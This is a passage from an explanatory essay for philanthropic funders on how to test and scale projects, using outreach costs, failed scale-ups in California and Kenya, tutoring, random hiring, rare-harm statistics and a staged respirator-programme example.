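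This kind of outreach soon reaches most of its audience, however. If there are a million such students, a campaign averaging four advertisements per student would reach 98 per cent of them for $1.6 million. A funder could repeat the campaign for each new intake, but could not usefully spend $100 million on it. The field would also need mentors for everyone who responded.

Targeting can also make a field less diverse, another outcome Gleave wanted to avoid. 80,000 Hours found that the people most likely to sign up often resembled those already in effective altruism, and that many of its most successful placements were on channels with mostly male audiences. It also worried about putting people off ideas that a better message might later have persuaded them of. A funder would struggle to detect this because people annoyed by an advertisement rarely answer the advertiser's surveys. In the $1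 million example, permanently putting off one viewer in 1,400 would offset all the lasting changes of view.

Building public support requires broad outreach, since a student's opinion counts the same as anyone else's in a poll. Broad outreach can also absorb far more money than outreach to students. Showing one advertisement to each of about 260 million American adults at 4 cents would cost around $10 million. If the effect wore off within a month and every repeat worked as well as the first, keeping opinion 0.7 points higher would cost about $125 million a year. That is a lot to pay for a change smaller than the error in most polls, and opinion would drift back when the advertising stopped. Broad advertising looks more useful when a close vote is coming up soon, or when most people have never heard of an issue.

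AI chatbots could hold a separate conversation with every voter, which might persuade people better than a 30-second advertisement. The conversations would be cheap to run, but the funder would still have to pay to attract people to them and to check the chatbot's claims. Preventing false ones in millions of private conversations would be hard. If the chatbot did not disclose its funder, exposure could discredit the cause, especially if the cause is warning people about manipulative AI.

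Passing a law depends on a much smaller group, such as committee members and the officials who draft the text. A funder can reach them through briefings and expert testimony for far less than $14 million, and can use local advertising to show a wavering legislator that voters care. This work requires knowledgeable people whom officials trust, so it can't grow as fast as an advertising budget.

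## Testing a project before paying for full scale

Before paying for a large project, a funder would normally pay for a pilot, a small version that tests whether the idea works. But a pilot can succeed for reasons that disappear when the project grows. *Will It Scale?* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2024) gives several examples.

### Why successful pilots mislead

One reason a project can do well in an early test and then fail at full scale is luck. The D.A.R.E. programme taught American schoolchildren to resist drugs, and an early study in Honolulu put the chance of a false positive at only 2 per cent. The government expanded the programme, and later studies found that it did not work.

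When most new ideas fail, a large share of successful pilots are due to luck. Suppose one idea in ten works, and pilots succeed for 80 per cent of the ideas that work and 5 per cent of those that don't. Of 1,000 pilots, 80 succeed because the idea works and 45 succeed by chance, so an idea whose pilot succeeds has a 64 per cent chance of working. A second, independent success raises this to 97 per cent. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, suggest that governments wait until the chance is at least 95 per cent. A funder of long shots can accept much lower odds if failure would only waste money.

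Pilots also tend to take place in favourable conditions. In early trials, salt fortified with iron reduced anaemia among adolescent women, but a later study of a broader population found no effect. A smart thermostat was expected to save a lot of energy, but most customers changed its settings. Pilot staff may be unusual too. *The Economics of Scale-Up* (Davis, Guryan and colleagues, 2017) quotes the sociologist Peter Rossi's warning that an ordinary agency can't match the skill and devotion of the people who run a small trial.

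Other problems appear only when a project is big enough to affect everyone else. In a small experiment in Seattle, Uber customers who received a $5 discount took enough extra rides to pay for it. When the company offered the discount more widely, there were too few drivers, so fares and waiting times rose and demand fell. Expanding a project can also raise its costs. A trial of Chinese lessons in a few Saudi schools could hire teachers who already lived nearby, but lessons for every child would require the government to bring in many more from abroad.

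When List and his colleagues opened a preschool in Chicago, they recruited the mixture of teachers who would normally apply to that district, because thousands of schools could not all have exceptional teachers. *Optimally generate policy-based evidence before scaling* (2024) recommends building such tests into the first trial. These trials cost more than an ordinary pilot, and Al-Ubaydli and List warn that funders who pay for expensive trials tend to favour famous professors at elite institutions.

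### Smaller classes in California

In Tennessee, researchers randomly assigned 11,600 children and their teachers to small or large classes. Classes a third smaller raised test scores by 0.15 standard deviations. Partly because of this result, California began reducing class sizes for its youngest pupils in 1996, from about 30 to 20, at a cost of more than $1 billion a year. Schools created 25,000 teaching posts in two years and filled many with people who had no experience or no full teaching certificate.

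In *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, Jepsen and Rivkin (2009) estimate that having ten fewer pupils in a class raised mathematics scores by 0.10 standard deviations and reading scores by 0.06. Having a first-year teacher instead of one with at least two years' experience lowered those scores by 0.10 and 0.07, so a child who moved to a smaller class with a new teacher gained almost nothing.

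But most children did not have a new teacher, so the loss across the state was small. The table shows Jepsen and Rivkin's simulated effects on mathematics scores in the first years, in standard deviations.

| Schools | Gain from smaller classes | Loss from less qualified teachers | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.126 | 0.010 | 0.116 |
| Few poor pupils | 0.138 | 0.007 | 0.131 |
| Mostly poor, black or Hispanic pupils | 0.114 | 0.015 | 0.099 |

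The loss was largest in the poorest schools, partly because many of their experienced teachers left for new jobs in richer areas. By 2001 the statewide loss had fallen to about 3 per cent of the gain. An earlier version of the study, *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, found larger losses, with weaker teaching cancelling the whole benefit in some schools with mostly black pupils.

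Davis and colleagues point out that California's gains were only a third to a half as large as Tennessee's, and attribute the gap to the new teachers. But the new teachers can't explain most of the gap, because Jepsen and Rivkin's estimate for smaller classes already adjusts for teachers' experience and certification. Jepsen and Rivkin suggest that a shortage of classrooms, or more mixed-age classes, may have reduced the benefit.

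Jepsen and Rivkin also found no sign that new teachers were worse in years when schools hired more of them. The main problem was inexperience, which is temporary. A funder whose project does worse during rapid hiring should therefore check whether the newcomers are improving before concluding that the project is too big.

### Contract teachers in Kenya

California's programme ran short of experienced staff, while Kenya's had problems with the organisation running it. Earlier trials had found that children learned more when charities gave schools an extra teacher on a short contract that the school could decline to renew. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced its own programme, and researchers tested it in 192 schools. They randomly assigned 64 schools to receive a teacher through World Vision, an international charity, 64 to receive one through the government, and 64 to receive no extra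 teacher.

Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) report in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* that test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in World Vision's schools but did not measurably rise in the government's, even though the teachers had identical contracts. Differences in the teachers' recorded characteristics explained little of this gap.

Management probably explains part of it. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, World Vision's teachers were in class 73 per cent of the time and were paid two months late, compared with 63 per cent and three months for the government's. Politics mattered too. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for everyone the government hired, so those teachers had less reason to believe their jobs depended on their work.

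The government hired 18,000 contract teachers in October 2010, four months after the trial began and a year before it ended. In the trial, children gained most, about 0.4 standard deviations, where teachers got the higher of two salaries and local committees were trained to oversee them. The national programme did not adopt the designs that worked best.

World Vision could not have run the national programme, since it worked in only a small fraction of Kenya's districts. A pilot should therefore include the organisation that will do the work at full scale. For example, if a government agency will take over the epidemic course for city officials, its staff should teach some of the pilot's classes.

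### Hiring at random to learn about a larger staff

A project that will need 1,000 staff usually starts by hiring the best 100 applicants, so its pilot shows what unusually good staff can do. Davis and colleagues propose a way to learn how all 1,000 would perform while paying only 100.

1. Advertise as if there were 1,000 posts, at the salary the full project would pay.
2. Rank the applicants and record the ranking.
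3. Hire 100 people at random from the top 1,000.
4. Assign pupils, patients or sites to them at random, so that nobody gets the easiest ones.
5. Measure each person's results. The average is an unbiased estimate of the average for all 1,000, and comparing results with ranks shows how performance would change at sizes in between.

How much an ordinary pilot would mislead depends on how well the employer can recognise good applicants. If quality and ranking scores are normally distributed, the average quality of the people hired is

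*ρ* × *i*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between an applicant's score and true quality, and *i* is the average score of those hired. Suppose 5,000 people apply. In standard deviations above the average applicant, *i* is 2.42 for the best 100 and 1.40 for the top 1,000.

| Correlation *ρ* | Quality of the best 100 | Quality of the top 1,000 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.18 | 1.26 | 0.92 |
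| 0.5 | 1.21 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

If an employer predicts quality badly, average staff quality declines little as the organization grows, because the first 100 hires were hardly better than anyone else. This makes growth more predictable, but the staff are worse at every size than those a better judge would have hired. In a simulation by Davis and colleagues, growing from 50 to 500 staff lowers average quality by about one standard deviation. If the variance of the prediction errors is ten times as large, average quality falls by only 0.26 standard deviations.

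The test gives the people in the pilot weaker staff than the project could have given them, but a compromise reduces this disadvantage. In the same simulation, the employer hires the best 25 applicants and draws another 25 at random from the next 475. To estimate the average quality of all 500, it weights the best 25 by one twentieth and the random 25 by nineteen twentieths. The average quality of the pilot's staff rises from 1.18 to 1.76, while the standard error of the estimate rises only from 0.09 to 0.10.

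The method can also estimate how much it would cost to maintain quality as a project grows. Davis and colleagues paid people on an online job site to answer questions about German translations. When the main test paid $1.50, the top 25 or so applicants got 33 per cent right, and Davis and colleagues estimated that the top 250 would get 28 per cent. At $4, the top 250 scored almost as well as the small group had at $1.50. Keeping quality nearly steady while growing tenfold therefore meant paying 167 per cent more per person.

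### What happened to tutoring

Davis and colleagues also studied Saga, a charity that gives intensive mathematics tutoring in Chicago high schools. Saga had ranked its tutors when it hired them. The researchers randomly matched 176 students to 49 tutors within their schools. Tutoring raised mathematics grades by an average of 0.49 points on a four-point scale, and the estimated effects of individual tutors varied by nearly two points. But the tutors Saga had ranked highest did no better than the others.

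The estimate is not very precise and allows for a decline of up to 0.004 points for each place in the ranking, or about 0.19 points from the first tutor to the last. All 49 had passed Saga's selection, so the result doesn't show how well rejected applicants would have taught. Still, it gave Saga some reason to expect hiring further down its list to do little damage.

Tutoring then spread across the United States after the pandemic. Education Week (2025) describes evaluations of pandemic-era programmes that found smaller gains than expected, or none. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) combined 282 randomised trials. In the studies most like a large American programme aimed at raising test scores, effects were only a third to a half as large as in the full set.

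A shortage of good tutors was probably not the main cause of the smaller gains. *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report* (Bhatt, Chau and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with eight school systems that found gains of 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. Students learned about as much per minute as in earlier studies of Saga, but they received only 631 to 2,287 minutes of tutoring in the year, compared with 2,030 to 4,940 in those studies. Schools said they had too many other demands on the timetable. Programmes costing $1,200 a student worked as well as those costing $2,000. Hiring tutors at random would have missed this problem, because the scarce input was time in the school day.

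### Projects whose results nobody can see

Saga's students had grades by the end of term, but a project meant to prevent a catastrophe may never have a result to measure. Its funder therefore has to use a proxy, something measurable that should be related to the risk. In the forum discussion *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, someone at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which works on detecting pandemics early, listed several proxies, such as whether researchers' methods can recognise a known virus without using information specific to it.

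Another participant replied that connecting such a test to the risk of catastrophe requires several guesses. Suppose a better method raises the share of test samples in which a laboratory finds a new virus by 30 percentage points. If half of dangerous outbreaks pass through a monitored site, officials act on a fifth of warnings, and acting prevents a tenth of the harm, the improvement prevents

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.3 per cent of the expected harm.

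If officials acted on four fifths of warnings, it would prevent 1.2 per cent. A drill in which officials receive a realistic warning might narrow that range, but a larger laboratory pilot would not.

Random hiring faces the same difficulty. A funder could hire AI safety researchers this way and count their accepted papers, but that count may have little to do with how much their work reduces risk. The method also works badly when a few people produce most of the value. If five of the top 1,000 applicants would each make an important discovery, a random 100 would have a 59 per cent chance of including none of them. The funder might then conclude that the whole group was mediocre. The method works much better for hiring technicians and trainers than for hiring people to find a new line of research.

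### Harm too rare for a pilot

Pilots are also poor at finding rare harm. If each trial independently has a chance *r* of causing harm, the probability that *n* trials cause none is (1 − *r*)^*n*. At a rate of 10 per cent, about one in 24 pilots of 30 trials would cause no harm, so 30 harmless trials are compatible with a rate of about 10 per cent. The table gives the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the rate.

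| Trials without harm | Highest plausible rate | Incidents per 1,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

Recording near misses as well as accidents can help a funder estimate the accident rate from the same number of trials. If about ten near misses happen for every real accident, 300 trials with neither suggest an accident rate of at most 0.1 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent suggested by the absence of accidents alone. This works only if the funder has good reason to trust the ratio and staff feel safe reporting their mistakes. Hiring someone to attack the project's security can also reveal in a week a weakness that years of normal operation would not.

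Some harms, such as publishing a dangerous virus's genetic sequence, can happen in a single trial, so the funder has to rule them out before the pilot starts.

### Paying in stages

A funder can limit its losses by paying for a project in stages and deciding at each stage whether to continue. The Long-Term Future Fund did this informally. In the *Long-Term Future Fund* thread, Gleave said that the fund set a higher bar for renewing a grant than for making one, because it was willing to fund projects that were likely to fail but not to keep funding projects that had clearly failed.

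For a large project, the funder and the grantee should agree on four things before the first payment.

- **Forecasts.** The founder and the funder each write down what they expect the pilot to achieve, with probabilities. Otherwise almost any result can look like success afterwards.
- **Review.** Somebody who gains nothing from expansion chooses the measurements and publishes the result. The reviewer's fee must not depend on what it is.
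- **Stopping conditions.** A number, a date and a named person decide whether the project continues. "Good progress" is too vague, because a founder with 30 employees can always find some.
- **Money for closing.** A separate account holds enough to pay staff while they look for work and to hand over equipment and records. This provides the safety net that Bergal suggested. To stop it from rewarding failure, the funder can pay staff the same amount of leave whether the project fails or simply ends.

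Gooen's experience illustrates a drawback of staging. If people who expect small grants design organisations that work best when small, a funder that offers only a pilot grant may get a project that can't grow. For example, the founder might keep records in a spreadsheet and approve every purchase personally, which works with 30 staff but not with 200.

The funder can avoid this by setting aside the money for the next stage at the start and stating the conditions for releasing it. It can also pay for a few things the pilot alone would not need, such as an experienced operations manager. A small fund may have to bring in a larger one. Habryka said he was trying to predict which LTFF projects could later get long-term support elsewhere. Gleave suggested a separate team, or even fund, for larger grants. A written agreement with the later funder would be safer than relying on a prediction.

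### What waiting costs

A test also delays the benefits of a good project. Suppose a project costs $40 million a year. It has a 60 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good a year and a 40 per cent chance of doing 50 units of harm. A one-year pilot costing $5 million would show whether it does good or harm. In the table, the project is useful for only three years, perhaps because the danger will have arrived by then.

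| Plan | Expected good | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run at full size for three years | 120 | $120 million |
| Test for a year, then run for two if it works | 120 | $53 million |
| Run at full size for a year, then stop if it fails | 160 | $88 million |

The pilot does as much good as the three-year commitment for less than half the money. If the project would be useful for only two years, starting at full size would do more good, 80 units compared with 60. With five years, the pilot would do more, 240 compared with 200. In general, if *p* is the chance that the project works, *b* its yearly good if it does and *h* its yearly harm if it doesn't, testing beats a permanent commitment when the test takes up less than

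(1 − *p*)*h* / (*pb*)

of the time available, which is one third in this example.

Starting at full size with a firm stopping condition does the most good. It produces 40 more units than the pilot for another $35 million, so a funder that requires less than about 1.1 units per million dollars should choose it. But this assumes that the organisation can hire everyone at once, that somebody can actually close it after a year, and that a year of harm is reversible. Few large projects meet all three conditions, and the pilot is better for those that don't.

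### A $40 million proposal, step by step

Suppose an organisation asks for $40 million a year to help waterworks, power stations and hospitals keep running in a severe pandemic. Each year, 200 technicians would visit 4,000 sites. At each site, they would give 100 essential workers a reusable respirator each, check the fit and hold a drill. The technicians would cost $20 million, the respirators $12 million at $30 each, and supervision and everything else $8 million.

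The funder expects the visits to prepare 1,200 sites a year that would otherwise be unprepared. It subtracts 300 because some employers and governments will buy less equipment themselves, and 100 because some workers will trust their respirators too much. The organisation also wants a central list of unprepared sites, which could help an attacker if it leaked. The funder estimates that a leak has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year and would do as much harm as losing 10,000 prepared sites, so it subtracts another 200. This leaves an expected net benefit equivalent to preparing 600 sites a year.

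The list is the easiest part to change. If each site keeps its own records, the funder puts the chance of a serious leak at 0.2 per cent, and the total rises to 780 sites. To allow for optimism, the funder then gives half the weight to this estimate and half to the average for similar proposals, which is about zero. That leaves 390 sites, or almost 10 per million dollars, which is above its bar of 8.

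Two other funders have already refused the proposal, one because it doesn't pay for equipment and the other because it was worried about the central list. The second funder withdraws its objection after reading the new plan.

The project looks able to grow, because technicians can follow a standard procedure and an inspector can check a respirator's fit. The organisation approached 800 sites at random and 600 agreed to take part, so finding sites should not be hard. But it has only three supervisors, who can each manage ten technicians. It could therefore use only 30 technicians in its first year, and most of the $40 million would go unspent.

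In the pilot, about 1,000 people apply to be technicians. The organisation ranks them and hires 30 at random from the top 200. Over six months, they visit 300 of the 600 sites, also chosen at random, while the other 300 wait. Outside inspectors then spend three months holding surprise drills at all 600.

The founder forecast in writing that 45 per cent of the visited sites will pass, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The full project needs a difference of at least 18.5 percentage points to meet the funder's bar. That difference would amount to 740 of 4,000 sites, and subtracting 420 for expected harm leaves 320, or 8 per million dollars. With 300 sites in each group, the margin of error is about 7 points, or somewhat more if technicians differ a lot, which is precise enough to distinguish the forecast result from a failure. The inspectors also compare how many respirators each group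 bought for itself, to test the guess about employers.

**Rare harm.** A respirator can be dangerous for someone with heart or lung disease. Even if none of the 30,000 workers in the pilot is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as one in 10,000, or 40 people a year at full scale. The funder therefore requires a medical questionnaire before each fitting and a record of everyone who feels unwell.

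**Stages.** The funder and the organisation agree on this plan.

| Stage | Staff | Payment | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, nine months | 3 supervisors, 30 technicians | $6 million | A difference of at least 18.5 points and no unresolved safety problem |
| Expansion, one year | 10 supervisors, 100 technicians | $20 million | The same difference in a new random sample of sites |
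| Full size, reviewed yearly | 20 supervisors, 200 technicians | $40 million a year | The same difference, and a cost of no more than $10,000 a site |

Waiting for the drills delays the expansion by three months. At full size the project should prepare about 390 sites a year, so the delay means at most about 98 fewer sites. The actual loss is smaller because seven of the best technicians spend those months training as supervisors, whom the expansion needs anyway. To make sure the organisation is built to grow, the funder sets aside the $20 million for expansion now, and the pilot's budget pays for an operations manager who has run a staff of 200.

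The funder puts $750,000 into a separate account, enough to pay 30 technicians for three months if the project closes. It then makes a first payment of $2 million to the organisation, which covers $750,000 in wages for the first three months, $900,000 for respirators at the first 300 sites and $350,000 for supervision and software. If the pilot fails, the total loss will be $6.75 million, and the workers will keep their respirators.
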